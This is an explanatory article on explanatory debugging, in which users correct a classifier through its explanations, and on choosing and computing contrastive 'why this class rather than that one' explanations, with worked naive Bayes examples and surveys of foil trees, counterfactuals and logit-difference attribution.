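# Explanatory debugging with contrastive explanations: how to explain a classifier so that its user can correct it

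## What explanatory debugging is and how its loop runs

Explanatory debugging is a way of building a classifier so that the person who uses it can also correct it. A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes, such as email into folders or card payments into normal and suspicious. It learns to do this from items that somebody has already sorted. The program shows the user the reasons for each prediction, and the user corrects the program by changing those reasons. Programmers use "debugging" to mean finding and removing faults in code. The word fits a little loosely here, because nobody wrote the rules that the classifier follows and the user has no code to read.

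Most software that learns lets users correct a wrong prediction but not the reason for it. Suppose Alice, an engineer, has an email program with three folders named hockey, baseball and project. Stanley, who runs her baseball team, sends her a message about the team's schedule, and the program files it under hockey. Alice drags it to baseball, which gives the classifier one more correctly labeled baseball message. But several words in the message contributed to the wrong prediction, most of them harmless, and the new label doesn't show which word was the bad reason. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010), in *Explanatory Debugging*, made the same complaint about spam filters, where the user can "scold the algorithm when it is wrong" but can't tell it why it was wrong.

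Waiting for enough correct labels to solve the problem often fails, as Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) explain in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*. In their example, Alice (whose name the example above borrows) has a colleague, Bob, who writes to her about both hockey and work. If she moves one of his hockey messages to the sports folder, she can only hope that the classifier picks up on the topic and not on the sender. She needs many more messages from Bob to separate the two, and the hockey season may be over by the time they arrive.

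Alice cannot hand the job to an expert either. The specialist who wrote the learning algorithm cannot repair every user's copy of the classifier, and would not know what Alice wants in her folders. Only she can say whether a prediction is right, so she has to be able to repair the classifier herself.

### Once round the loop

The loop starts when the classifier predicts which class an item belongs to. The classes are the possible answers, here Alice's three folders. The classifier bases its prediction on features, which are pieces of information about the item, such as the presence of the word "stanley" or punctuation. Some classifiers also use the absence of a word as a feature.

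The user sees an explanation with each prediction. EluciDebug, the email-sorting prototype that Kulesza and colleagues presented in 2015, shows one beside every message. At the top is a cloud of the words from the message that the classifier used. Each word's colour shows which folder it is evidence for, and its size shows how strong that evidence is. Below the cloud, a bar chart shows the number of messages in each folder, because the classifier is also more likely to choose folders with more messages. At the bottom, the display combines the two factors into a degree of certainty.

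Now Alice can correct something more specific than the label. She sees "stanley" in large letters in the colour of hockey and understands the mistake. The hockey messages keep mentioning the Stanley Cup, and the man who runs her baseball team is called Stanley. She lowers the word's importance for hockey or raises it for baseball. She does this on the explanation itself rather than in a separate settings menu, so she can apply what she has just learned without moving to another part of the screen.

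The classifier updates at once, and the update affects every message that contains the word. Correcting a reason can therefore fix mistakes that Alice has not noticed yet, but it can also introduce new ones just as widely. For this reason, the last step of the loop is to show her what changed. AutoCoder, a prototype from 2010, put a black dot next to each prediction that had just changed and faded the dot as later corrections left that prediction alone. Alice reviews the changes, perhaps finds that a message about the hockey final is now classified as baseball, and starts the loop again.

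Each round is also meant to improve Alice's mental model, which is her own picture of how the classifier works and the basis on which she predicts what it will do next. People form mental models even without explanations, but those models are often wrong. Alice might believe that the program recognises senders, when it only counts words. Explanatory debugging assumes that explanations improve the user's mental model and that a better mental model leads to better corrections. Both assumptions are empirical claims. In their own test of EluciDebug, Kulesza and colleagues report that participants' understanding of the system rose by 52%.

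The loop also takes time, and if Alice spends longer tuning word weights than she would have spent filing the messages by hand, she has gained nothing.

### From paper printouts to eight principles

The 2010 work began with a study that used printouts instead of software. The task was transcript coding, in which social scientists label each segment of a recorded session with one of a few codes. Kulesza and colleagues gave printed transcripts to nine students who knew no machine learning and told them that a computer had assigned the codes. In fact, a researcher had coded the transcripts by hand, and the team had then changed 30% of the codes at random to create errors for the students to fix. The students marked up the printouts while talking aloud, for 30 minutes without explanations and then for 20 minutes with explanations printed next to the codes.

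Before the explanations, almost all of the students thought that the computer looked for single keywords, and none thought that a missing word could count. Afterwards, seven said that the relation between neighbouring pieces of text mattered, five mentioned combinations of words, and five described the reasoning as a matter of probability. They did not fully understand the probabilities, because they took them for fixed rules under which the strongest keyword always determines the outcome. The study had only nine participants and no real classifier behind the codes, so it cannot show whether explanations help people correct a classifier. It does show that explanations can change people's mental models within an hour, which the whole approach depends on.

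The next system, AutoCoder, waited until the user had coded three segments, then predicted the codes of the rest and listed the features behind each prediction. Users could delete a reason that looked wrong or highlight text to create a new one. The new reasons could include combinations that were not already among the classifier's features, such as a question mark in one segment followed by "OK" in the next.

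Seventy-four people then tried it. The team compared four versions that displayed different information, and measured each classifier by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the labels the classifier gives are correct with how many of the correct labels it finds. The baseline was a classifier trained only on the same participants' label changes. In one version, which added a pie chart of the program's confidence and a bar comparing how often each code came up, the participants' explanations raised the score by 18% on average. Individual results in that version ranged from a loss of 33% to a gain of 204%. The other three versions showed no significant improvement, and many corrections made the classifier worse.

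One success in four is a weak result, and outcomes varied enormously within that one version. The trial does establish that users who can change the classifier's reasons can also make it worse. It could not settle how to steer people towards corrections that help, as Kulesza and colleagues acknowledged. *Why-oriented end-user debugging of naive Bayes text classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011), a follow-up by the same group, examined the barriers that users run into and the information they need to get past them.

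The 2015 paper turned this experience into design principles. The accepted manuscript, which City, University of London hosts, has seven of them. The published *Principles of Explanatory Debugging* (2015), from the proceedings of that year's Intelligent User Interfaces conference, has an eighth, "be iterative", which stands at the head of the list. Four principles concern the explanation:

- Be iterative: let the user learn how the classifier works over many short exchanges, not from one long lesson.
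- Be sound: put nothing in an explanation that is untrue of the classifier.
- Be complete: leave out nothing that the classifier uses.
- Do not overwhelm: keep the explanation concrete and small enough that the user will read it.

The other four concern the correction:

- Be actionable: make the explanation itself the thing that the user edits.
- Be reversible: let the user undo a correction easily.
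- Always honour feedback: never let a correction seem to disappear without effect.
- Show incremental changes: make even the small effects of each correction visible.

Earlier findings give specific reasons for some of these principles, which might otherwise look like general good practice in software. For example, the call for reversibility is explicitly based on the finding that users' corrections can make the predictions worse.

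Soundness is the extent to which an explanation's statements are true of the model, meaning what the classifier has learned and now computes with. Completeness is the extent to which the explanation covers all of the model. Suppose the program explains Alice's misfiled message with the single line "this message contains 'stanley', which is common in your hockey folder". That explanation is perfectly sound but far from complete, since it omits the other words and the sizes of the folders. If the line instead named "goalie", a word that does not occur in the message, the explanation would be unsound, however much detail was added. Pursuing both qualities to the limit conflicts with the fourth principle, which Kulesza and colleagues present as a counterweight to them.

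### Fact and foil

None of the eight principles mentions contrast. The idea comes from work in philosophy and psychology on what people want to know when they ask why something happened. A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this class rather than that one?" Alice, for example, wants to know why the program chose hockey when she expected baseball, not every reason for choosing hockey. The predicted class, here hockey, is called the fact. The explanation contrasts it with the foil, which is usually the class the user expected, here baseball.

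Contrastive explanations fit fairly easily into explanatory debugging because the early prototypes were already partly contrastive. The 2010 printouts gave two reasons for the code assigned to a segment and two against each of the other codes. With four codes, that made eight reasons per segment, six of them about codes that nobody may have had in mind. The students also reasoned by contrast. The researchers counted 34 occasions on which someone reached a code by ruling out the others, as when one participant chose "None" because the speaker was neither looking for information nor losing it. The team planned for AutoCoder to accept corrections of that kind as well, but ran out of time to build this in.

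EluciDebug's explanations are contrastive, though not labeled as such. The size of a word in its cloud depends on how much more probable the word is in one folder than in the other. This required no theory of contrast because each explanation compared only two folders, hockey and baseball, and with two classes, "why hockey?" and "why hockey rather than baseball?" have the same answer. With Alice's third folder, project, the answers differ, because some of the evidence for hockey counts against project but doesn't help distinguish hockey from baseball.

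### The classifier and its first mistake

Kulesza and colleagues built EluciDebug on multinomial naive Bayes, an old method for sorting text. It is simple enough to run by hand, which makes it easier to see what an explanation has to report. Their principles apply to the classifier as well as the interface. The classifier must update immediately when the user corrects it, and it must be simple enough that a sound and fairly complete explanation stays readable. They left open whether other kinds of model could meet these requirements, or what changes those models would need.

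The method calculates, for each class c, the probability that a document d belongs to it:

Pr(c | d) = Pr(c) × Pr(d | c) / Pr(d)

Pr(c) is the probability of the class before anyone has read a word of the document. The classifier estimates it as the share of the training documents that sit in class c, so a full folder starts with an advantage. Pr(d) is the same for every class and serves only to make the results add up to 1. The words enter through the remaining term:

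Pr(d | c) = Pr(w₁ | c)^f₁ × Pr(w₂ | c)^f₂ × …

Each w is a word, and its exponent f is the number of times it occurs in the document, so a word that occurs twice counts twice. A word that does not occur has an exponent of 0, which multiplies the result by 1 and leaves it unchanged. This spares the user explanations about missing words, which were among the least popular parts of AutoCoder (one participant found them "very confusing"). The method is called "naive" because it treats words as if they occurred independently of each other once the class is known. It ignores word order and phrases, although the students in 2010 talked more about combinations of words than about single ones. AutoCoder used a variant that could handle sequences. The plain version can't, but its calculation fits into a few lines.

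The probability of a word within a class comes from counting:

Pr(w | c) = (F + p) / (the sum of F + p over all words)

F is the number of times the word occurs in the training documents of class c. The pseudo-count, p, is an invented number of occurrences, normally 1 for each word, that the method adds to F. Without it, a single word that had never occurred in a folder would multiply that folder's result by zero, however well everything else fitted. The user can also correct the classifier by changing the pseudo-count.

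Alice's classifier has a vocabulary of only five words, and her three folders are the same size. The numbers, like the message, are invented. The table shows smoothed counts, each the real count plus a pseudo-count of 1, and every row adds up to 100.

| Folder | team | stanley | goalie | inning | schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hockey | 40 | 20 | 29 | 1 | 10 |
| baseball | 40 | 2 | 1 | 37 | 20 |
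| project | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 87 |

So "stanley" actually occurred 19 times in the hockey messages, once in the baseball messages and never in the project messages. Each row adds up to 100, so the probability of a word in a folder is its smoothed count divided by 100.

Stanley's message contains "stanley", "team" and "schedule" once each. The folders are equally full, so Pr(c) is one third for all of them and makes no difference to the comparison. That leaves three products, with the words in the order just given:

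- hockey: 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.00800
- baseball: 0.02 × 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.00160
- project: 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.87 = 0.00087

The products add up to 0.01047. Dividing each by that sum gives hockey 76%, baseball 15% and project 8% (these total 99% because of rounding). The classifier files the message under hockey, but Alice expected baseball.

The table also shows how little her new label would do. Once she drags the message to baseball, the baseball row gains one occurrence of each of the message's three words, including "team" and "schedule", which didn't cause the error. The smoothed count for "stanley" in that row goes from 2 to 3, while the hockey row still has 20.

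## Choosing the class to contrast with

Before the program can explain to Alice why it chose the hockey folder over another, its designer has to decide which other folder to compare it with. The choice matters because the program chose hockey over baseball and over project for different reasons. "Stanley" is far more common in hockey than in either of the other folders. "Team" is four times as common in hockey as in project, but equally common in hockey and baseball. The explanation should therefore mention "team" when it compares hockey with project, but not when it compares hockey with baseball, because the word made no difference to that choice.

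### Why explain by contrast at all

In the philosophy of science, van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, argued that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, not an argument or a list of facts, and that the context decides which question somebody is asking. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, discusses van Fraassen's example, "Why did Adam eat the apple?" The person asking may wonder why Adam ate the apple rather than throwing it away, why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why Adam ate it rather than Satan. "Because he was hungry" is a decent answer to the first question but doesn't answer the second. The possibilities being compared form the question's contrast class, and a good answer shows why one of them came true rather than the others.

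A why-question also has presuppositions, and van Fraassen's theory allows for replies that correct them instead of answering the question. "Why hockey rather than baseball?" presupposes that the message is in hockey and not in baseball. If Alice has misread the screen, she needs to learn that before she hears any reasons.

Lipton's *Making a Difference* uses a famine in India to show how the right answer changes with the foil. A peasant there blames the drought, while a World Health Organization official blames the government for not storing enough food. They agree about what happened, but the peasant is comparing this year with other years in India, when there was no drought, and the official is comparing India with other countries. If those countries also had a drought but no famine, the drought doesn't explain the difference, even though it was still a cause of the famine.

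In *Contrastive Explanation*, Lipton (1990) defends the view that to explain something is to give its causes. Most events have too many causes to list, so Lipton adds a rule for choosing among them, called the difference condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening.

The word "counterpart" distinguishes the difference condition from an earlier rule by the philosopher David Lewis, who asked for a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. Lewis's example was his visit to Monash University in 1979, when he might have gone to Oxford instead. Monash's invitation passes his test because it helped cause his visit there and would not have caused him to go to Oxford. Lipton objects that the invitation would still pass if Oxford had invited him too, even though it would not then explain why he chose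 Monash. In that case, the Monash invitation fails the difference condition because the Oxford invitation is its counterpart.

The word "team" in Alice's email raises the same problem. Its smoothed count of 40 in the hockey row helped hockey, and that count would not have helped baseball, so Lewis's rule would allow the word into the explanation. But the word's count in the baseball row is also 40, which is like a second invitation, so the difference condition excludes it.

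In other respects the condition fits a classifier only loosely. It requires the counterpart to be absent, but "stanley" does occur in the baseball folder, just ten times less often than in the hockey folder. "Schedule" is twice as common in baseball as in hockey, so it counts against the prediction. Lipton leaves open how to handle several differences that work against each other, so a program needs its own arithmetic to weigh them. Another difficulty he raises mostly disappears for a classifier. When we ask why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, only one of the two things happened, so there is no second case to inspect. But the classifier calculated scores for both hockey and baseball, so the program can compare the two calculations.

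The computer scientist Tim Miller applied this line of thought to AI. One reason to explain contrastively is that people ask for explanations when something has surprised them, and the foil is what they expected instead. Another is that it takes less effort, because the explainer needs to know only the causes that separate the fact from the foil, and the person who asked has less to take in. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, go further, arguing that an explanation must be contrastive to mean anything to people. They built a text classifier that highlights words as evidence for one class over another. But they took the premise from cognitive research and illustrated their system with examples, so the paper doesn't show whether users do better with it.

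### Questions that seem to have no foil

Alice might open an explanation out of curiosity, with no other folder in mind. Philosophers have raised the same objection about why-questions in general, since many don't seem to contrast the fact with anything. Gijsbers replies that one can always read "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not P?" He grants that this reading is optional. With it, a single theory covers all why-questions.

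This doesn't help a designer much, though it may satisfy a philosopher, because "not hockey" isn't a folder. Lipton points out that the question "why this rather than not this?" is also awkward because it asks how things would have been earlier if something had turned out differently later. If a match had not lit, for example, we can't say whether anybody would still have struck it. In the same way, if Alice's message had not gone to hockey, it might have gone to baseball or to project, and each would need a different explanation.

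The open question is also harder than the question about baseball. According to Gijsbers, a contrastive question never gets harder when its fact becomes less specific or its foil becomes more specific. Both questions have the same fact, that the message went to hockey. The foil "it went to baseball" is more specific than "it went somewhere other than hockey", so the question about baseball cannot be the harder one. An answer that covers every other folder also covers baseball, but an answer about baseball may not cover the project folder.

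The philosophers Dennis Temple and John Carroll object more radically that contrast adds nothing. They think "Why P rather than Q?" is just two ordinary questions, "Why P?" and "Why not Q?" Gijsbers answers with a case of Lipton's. Lipton's taste for contemporary plays explains why he went to see *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went to see *Jumpers*, since he might have stayed at home. Only the contrastive question lets him take for granted that he went to one of the two. Gijsbers considers this decisive, and for software it probably is. When Alice asks about hockey and baseball, the program can take for granted that the message belongs to one of her sports, which is why it can drop "team".

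The argument also counts against one-sided explanations, which give reasons for the predicted class and don't mention any other class. Lipton had said that to explain why Kate rather than Frank won a prize, it isn't enough to say that she wrote a good essay, because hers had to be better than his. Gijsbers adds that if Frank may have written a good essay too, "she wrote a good essay" doesn't even explain why Kate won. The line "this message contains 'team', which is common in your hockey folder" is true but has the same defect, because the word may be common in Alice's baseball folder too.

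Sometimes "rather than" introduces another item instead of another class. Suppose Stanley had sent two messages and the program had filed one under baseball and the other under hockey. Alice might ask why the program treated them differently. Gijsbers calls this a contrast of parallels. Answering her question takes two explanations, one for each message, that apply the same general rule to different facts. A program that offers only folders as foils cannot answer it.

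### Ways to find the foil

When a program has only two classes, the foil is always the other class. If a bank's system marks a card payment as suspicious, the foil can only be "normal". Borg and Bex (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions*, make the same point about a loan decision, where the foil of "yes" is "no". But in a medical diagnosis, any of the other diagnoses might be the foil. Borg and Bex conclude that no single strategy suits every application.

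With three or more classes, the most reliable method is to ask the user. Alice picks baseball from a list, and the program explains why it chose hockey rather than baseball, without having to guess which class she had in mind. But EluciDebug shows an explanation beside every message before the user has asked anything, and a program that works this way has to choose the first foil itself. A list of folders also doesn't help a user who can't say what she expected.

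The usual default is the second most likely class. In *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018) describe a method that lets the user choose the foil (the class to contrast with) or infers one from the classifier's output. They always used the second most likely class in their trials, and they concede that it may not be the contrast the user wants. They suggest a feedback loop that would teach the program which foil people ask for in which situations, but they left building it to later work.

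In Alice's case the default happens to work. Baseball came second with 15% and project third with 8%, so the program would explain hockey against baseball without asking. A small change to the message is enough to break it. If Stanley had written "schedule" twice, the exponent for that word would be 2 and the three products would be:

- hockey: 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.10² = 0.00080
- baseball: 0.02 × 0.40 × 0.20² = 0.00032
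- project: 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.87² = 0.00076

Hockey would still win, with 43%, but project would come second with 40% and baseball would drop to 17%. Alice would still expect baseball, since she knows who Stanley is, but the program would explain why the message did not go to project. The runner-up depends on the classifier's word counts, while the foil depends on what Alice knows. The two will often agree when the classifier is fairly good. But the user of a debugging tool most needs an explanation when the classifier is wrong, and then its second guess may be wrong too.

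Alice's own actions are a better clue. When she drags the message to baseball, she identifies the foil without having to answer a question, and the program can respond with the words that separate the two folders. However, the program gets the foil only after she has noticed the mistake, so this method can't help her notice one. It still suits explanatory debugging well, because the explanation arrives while she is already making a correction.

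A program can also try to predict what the user expected. Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2024), in *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems*, do this for a smart home, where rules switch devices on and off. When something surprising happens, their software looks for the rule that the user most likely thought would apply. It scores each rule on four factors:

- how similar its conditions are to those of the rule that did apply
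- whether the user wrote it
- how often it has run
- how often the system has explained it before

For the first factor, the software divides the number of conditions that two rules share by the number of distinct conditions in both. Suppose one rule turns on a fan when the room is occupied and above 25°C, and another turns on the air conditioning when both conditions hold and it is summer. The rules share two of three distinct conditions, so their similarity is 2/3. A user who sees the air conditioning start may well have expected the fan. The software then puts the four scores on a common scale and measures how far each rule is from the best and worst values on every factor. The rule that does best on this comparison supplies the foil.

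If no rule ran, there are no conditions to compare and the software uses the other three factors. If an error occurred, it skips the scoring and takes the last rule that ran before the error. Herbold and colleagues showed that the method is feasible in four test scenarios, but this doesn't show how often its guess matches what people expected. An email program could copy the approach and favour folders that Alice created herself or uses often, or those whose words overlap with hockey's. Baseball would score well on overlap, because "team" is equally common in both. But a wrong guess of this kind may be harder for Alice to spot than a wrong runner-up, since she can't see the scores behind it.

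The cautious alternative is to cover every possible contrast instead of choosing one. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) does this for programs that choose actions based on goals, beliefs and preferences (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention). If the user asks "why did you do that?" without naming an alternative, the method finds every valid foil, meaning every action the program could have taken instead. It then combines the answers, keeping any reason that belongs to the answer for at least one foil.

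His example is an office robot that fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts. The robot wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a colleague's card was available, Ann was not in her office (where there is better coffee), it preferred its own card to somebody else's, and it preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. If the user asks why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, the explanation keeps only two of these parts, that it had its own card and that it preferred its own card to somebody else's.

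Borg and Bex also combine foils. They study programs that reach a conclusion by weighing arguments that attack one another, and they treat every argument that directly attacks the conclusion as a foil. One example is a police system that judges whether a web shop is fraudulent. There, the combined answer is just the separate answers put together.

Combining the contrasts guarantees that Alice's foil is covered. But for her message, the combined answer would list "stanley", which favours hockey over both other folders, and "team", which favours it over project. The contrast with baseball alone had left "team" out. With twenty folders, most words in a message would favour the prediction over at least one other folder, so the answer would be little shorter than a list of all the words. It seems better for Alice's program to start with the runner-up, let her switch to another folder with one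 click, and replace the foil as soon as she drags the message.

If the program gets the foil wrong, Alice may correct the wrong thing. Suppose she asks about baseball and gets an answer about project. The answer names "stanley", which she might still recognise as the cause of the error, but it also names "team". If she decides that "team" is the cause and cuts its smoothed count in the hockey row from 40 to 20, the row adds up to 80 instead of 100, and every other word in it gains a larger share. Hockey's product falls only from 0.00800 to 0.00781, still almost five times baseball's, so the message stays in hockey. Alice has also distorted the count of a word that wasn't causing the error.

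### Contrastive explanations in front of users

Winikoff tested whether contrastive explanations serve people better than full ones, in one of the few experiments that compare the two directly. He first measured the length of both kinds on 1,000 randomly generated programs. Once the full explanation had more than about ten parts, the contrastive one hardly grew, so the difference in length increased with the size of the full explanation. One would expect people to prefer the shorter version.

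He then recruited participants online and assigned each at random to one of three groups, which received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Everyone read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Of 161 responses, he discarded 30 because the participant failed at least one attention check and another 27 because the answers about trust were inconsistent, which left 104.

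At the end, all participants saw both kinds of explanation for each scenario and said which they preferred. They preferred the contrastive explanation in the first two scenarios and the full one in the next two, and showed no significant preference in the last two. The groups that had received explanations during the survey had rated the quality and level of detail of those explanations as they went. Winikoff found no significant difference between the ratings for full and contrastive explanations in any scenario.

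The third scenario may be a case of a mismatched foil. The robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation compared this with tossing it in the air. The explanation left out that the pancake was ready to flip, because that is true for both methods, so it didn't help anyone wondering why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment. Winikoff offers this as a plausible reason why people preferred the full explanation. He thought of it after seeing the results and didn't test it, but it is what the philosophy would predict. He recommends letting users name the foil themselves.

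Participants reported more trust with contrastive explanations than with full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 against 3.0 for the pancake robot (p = 0.009) and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone (p = 0.04). Participants with contrastive explanations were also more confident that the robot had acted correctly in the first two scenarios. They felt they understood it better in only one of the six scenarios (p = 0.04). If the six tests are independent, at least one will give a result that strong by chance about a quarter of the time, so the evidence for this difference in understanding is weak.

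Neither full nor contrastive explanations raised trust significantly above the level of the group that got no explanation. In two scenarios, people who received full explanations were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who received none. People who received contrastive explanations showed no such drop. Winikoff suspects that explanations which are too long or too complex put people off.

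It is doubtful how much of this applies to Alice. The robot and the drone behaved properly, so it was good that people trusted them more, but Alice's classifier has made a mistake and she should trust it less on messages that mention Stanley. The experiment recorded how well participants felt they understood the system, but they didn't have to predict what it would do or correct it. The scenario also supplied the foil, so participants hadn't themselves asked the question that the contrastive explanation answered.

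Finding out what went wrong is closer to Alice's task, and Winikoff reports one earlier result on it. Omeiza and colleagues explained a self-driving car's actions to two groups of people, giving one group contrastive explanations and the other answers to a plain "why?". The groups did not differ significantly in how well they understood the car, but the group given contrastive explanations was significantly better at working out who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

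## Working out what separates the two classes

Once the program has a foil, it has to work out which features made the classifier choose the fact instead. For naive Bayes the calculation is exact and short enough to do by hand. Other classifiers need more complex methods, and most of the results are approximate. But the methods of 2026 for neural networks still start from the same comparison as for Alice's email, so this section covers naive Bayes first.

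### One ratio for each word

To compare hockey with baseball, the program divides the probability of one by the probability of the other. The result is the odds of the fact against the foil:

Pr(hockey | d) / Pr(baseball | d) = [Pr(hockey) / Pr(baseball)] × [Pr(w₁ | hockey) / Pr(w₁ | baseball)]^f₁ × [Pr(w₂ | hockey) / Pr(w₂ | baseball)]^f₂ × …

Pr(d) cancels, which leaves the ratio of the folder sizes and one ratio for each word. A ratio above 1 favours hockey, a ratio below 1 favours baseball, and a ratio of exactly 1 makes no difference. For Stanley's message the ratios are:

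| | Hockey against baseball | Hockey against project |
|---|---|---|
| folder size | 1 | 1 |
| team | 0.40 / 0.40 = 1 | 0.40 / 0.10 = 4 |
| stanley | 0.20 / 0.02 = 10 | 0.20 / 0.01 = 20 |
| schedule | 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5 | 0.10 / 0.87 ≈ 0.115 |
| product | 5 | about 9.2 |

The classifier therefore rates hockey five times as probable as baseball, which agrees with its probabilities of 76% and 15%. Hockey's lead comes entirely from "Stanley", and "schedule" halves it.

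A program that used only the hockey folder would instead show Alice the message's words ranked by their probability under hockey. This would put "team" ahead of "stanley" and make "schedule" look like a reason for hockey.

EluciDebug's word cloud already used these ratios to size its words. Kulesza and colleagues divided the larger of a word's two probabilities by the smaller, so the ratio never fell below 1. In Alice's program, "stanley" would be sized by a factor of 10 and shown in hockey's colour, while "schedule" would be sized by a factor of 2 and shown in baseball's. "Team" would have the smallest possible size. With three folders, the program would have to redraw the cloud whenever she switched foils.

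Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The natural logarithms of the ratios against baseball are 0 for "team", 2.30 for "stanley" and −0.69 for "schedule", and they add up to 1.61, the logarithm of 5. This form suits a bar chart better because equally strong evidence for and against the fact gets bars of equal length. The calculation also carries over to neural networks in this form.

Both versions include everything that affects the prediction, so Alice could multiply the ratios herself and get the classifier's odds. This works because naive Bayes treats words as independent, so "stanley" contributes a factor of 10 whatever else the message contains. If a classifier also used combinations of words, the effect of "stanley" would depend on the other words in the message, and no single number could describe it.

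### Rules for a classifier that nobody can look into

When the designer can't see or understand the classifier's calculation, they can only feed in items and look at the predictions. Van der Waa and colleagues reject the shortcut of ranking features by their importance for hockey and for baseball and then comparing the two rankings, because a feature can hold the same rank in both while the classifier uses it in entirely different ways.

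Their foil tree takes another route. It is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a "leaf" with a prediction, and it serves as a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the classifier. Building and reading one takes eight steps:

1. Take the classifier's prediction as the fact.
2. Settle on the foil.
3. Sample or generate other items, and let the classifier label them.
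4. Train a decision tree on those labels to tell the foil from everything else, giving more weight to items that resemble the one in question.
5. Find the fact-leaf, where the item in question ends up.
6. Find a foil-leaf, which predicts the foil. By default this is the one with the fewest questions between it and the fact-leaf.
7. Discard the questions that the two paths share, and merge any remaining questions about the same feature.
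8. Put the remaining differences into words.

Suppose the tree for baseball first tests whether a message contains "inning", and predicts baseball if it does. Stanley's message doesn't contain the word, so Alice would learn that the message would have gone to baseball if it had. This is true of her classifier, since adding "inning" once raises baseball to 87%. But the explanation leaves out "stanley", the word she needs to find. A foil tree shows how an item differs from nearby members of the foil class, and the shortest description of that difference may omit the strongest evidence for the fact.

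The direction of the question matters too. For "why hockey and not baseball?" the program trains a tree to recognise baseball, and for "why baseball and not hockey?" it trains one to recognise hockey. The two trees may test different features. Even if the trees were alike, the program would keep different rules in step 7, because it keeps those on the foil's side and the foil has changed. With naive Bayes, swapping the classes only inverts each ratio, so "stanley" goes from 10 to one tenth. It is easy to lose track of the direction in a tree, and the sample dialogue in the foil-tree paper has the rules for two species of iris the wrong way round.

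Van der Waa and colleagues tested the method in 2018 on three standard datasets: 150 iris flowers from three species, 769 diabetes records and 297 heart-disease records. They trained a random forest, a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network on each dataset, then built foil trees for all of them. The explanations had 1.33 rules on average, although the data had between 4 and 13 features. Mean fidelity, the F1 score of the tree's answers against the classifier's, was 0.93, and the lowest was 0.86. Each explanation took at most about a tenth of a second.

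These are good numbers for small problems, but the explanations are short partly because the method picks the nearest foil-leaf. That leaf may cover only a few items or predict them badly, and van der Waa and colleagues suggest a search that would accept a longer path to a more accurate leaf. The diabetes data have only two classes, so there was no choice of foil. With three of the four classifiers tested on them, the tree sometimes found no difference between fact and foil, so the explanation contained no rules and gave the user no information. This can happen when the tree puts the item itself in the foil class, contrary to the classifier it is meant to imitate.

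Another family of methods searches for a changed item instead of a rule. Its product is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what change to the input would have changed the prediction. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, trace the approach to Wachter and colleagues, who set it up in 2017 as a search for the item x′ that keeps this sum small:

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original item, f the classifier and y′ the output the user wants. The first term penalises outputs that differ from y′, the second penalises distance from x, and λ sets the balance between them. Since y′ can be any class, the user can choose the foil.

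Some searches of this kind don't aim for a particular class. In 2018 Dhurandhar and colleagues proposed explanations based on pertinent negatives, which are things missing from an item whose presence would have changed the prediction. As van der Waa and colleagues describe it, the method looks for the smallest change that leads to any other class. In Stanley's message the missing word is "inning", and adding it happens to lead to the folder Alice has in mind. If the search may also delete words, removing "stanley" is just as small a change. Hockey's product is then 0.040, baseball's 0.080 and project's 0.087, so the message goes to project, and the explanation would show Alice how to get a message about baseball into her work folder.

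Even with the right target, a counterfactual explanation serves a slightly different need. It suits a loan applicant, who can change the application. Alice wants to change the classifier, not Stanley's message, so a counterfactual helps her only to the extent that it leads her to the feature at fault.

State and colleagues' own tool, REASONX, is a 2026 successor to both lines of work. It translates each path through a decision tree into a set of linear inequalities, and the user can add more as conditions. It returns rules, changed items or both. The user can also leave parts of the item unspecified. In a toy example, a tree predicts that a cup of water is liquid if the room temperature plus the warmth added by a heater is between 0 and 100 degrees. Given only a room temperature of −10 degrees, REASONX can calculate that the water is liquid when the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees.

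REASONX is attractive for explanatory debugging because a user could rule out useless answers in advance, for example by keeping the sender fixed. The tree it uses can be the classifier itself or a surrogate. If it is a surrogate, REASONX depends on the tree's fidelity, as the foil tree did. It can report that fidelity for each leaf, which is more informative than an average, because an average of 0.93 may hide a poor match where the user is looking. The tool handles tabular data, so it could work with a word-count table like Alice's but not with raw text or images.

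### Subtracting one class score from another

A neural network gives a designer more to work with than its predictions. Its last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit and written z. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_fact = exp(z_fact) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

If one divides the probability of the fact by that of the foil, the long sum cancels, and the logarithm of the odds is a plain difference:

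ln(p_fact / p_foil) = z_fact − z_foil

In Alice's classifier, the logarithm of each folder's product serves as its score. Hockey scores −4.83 and baseball −6.44, a difference of 1.61, as before. So for a neural network, the task is to divide z_fact − z_foil among the input features. Dividing up a result in this way is called attribution.

Many older methods attribute the score of only one class. Most of them use the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes when an input changes slightly. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows why this can mislead. Adding the same function of the input to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, but it can change the gradients of the individual scores into almost anything.

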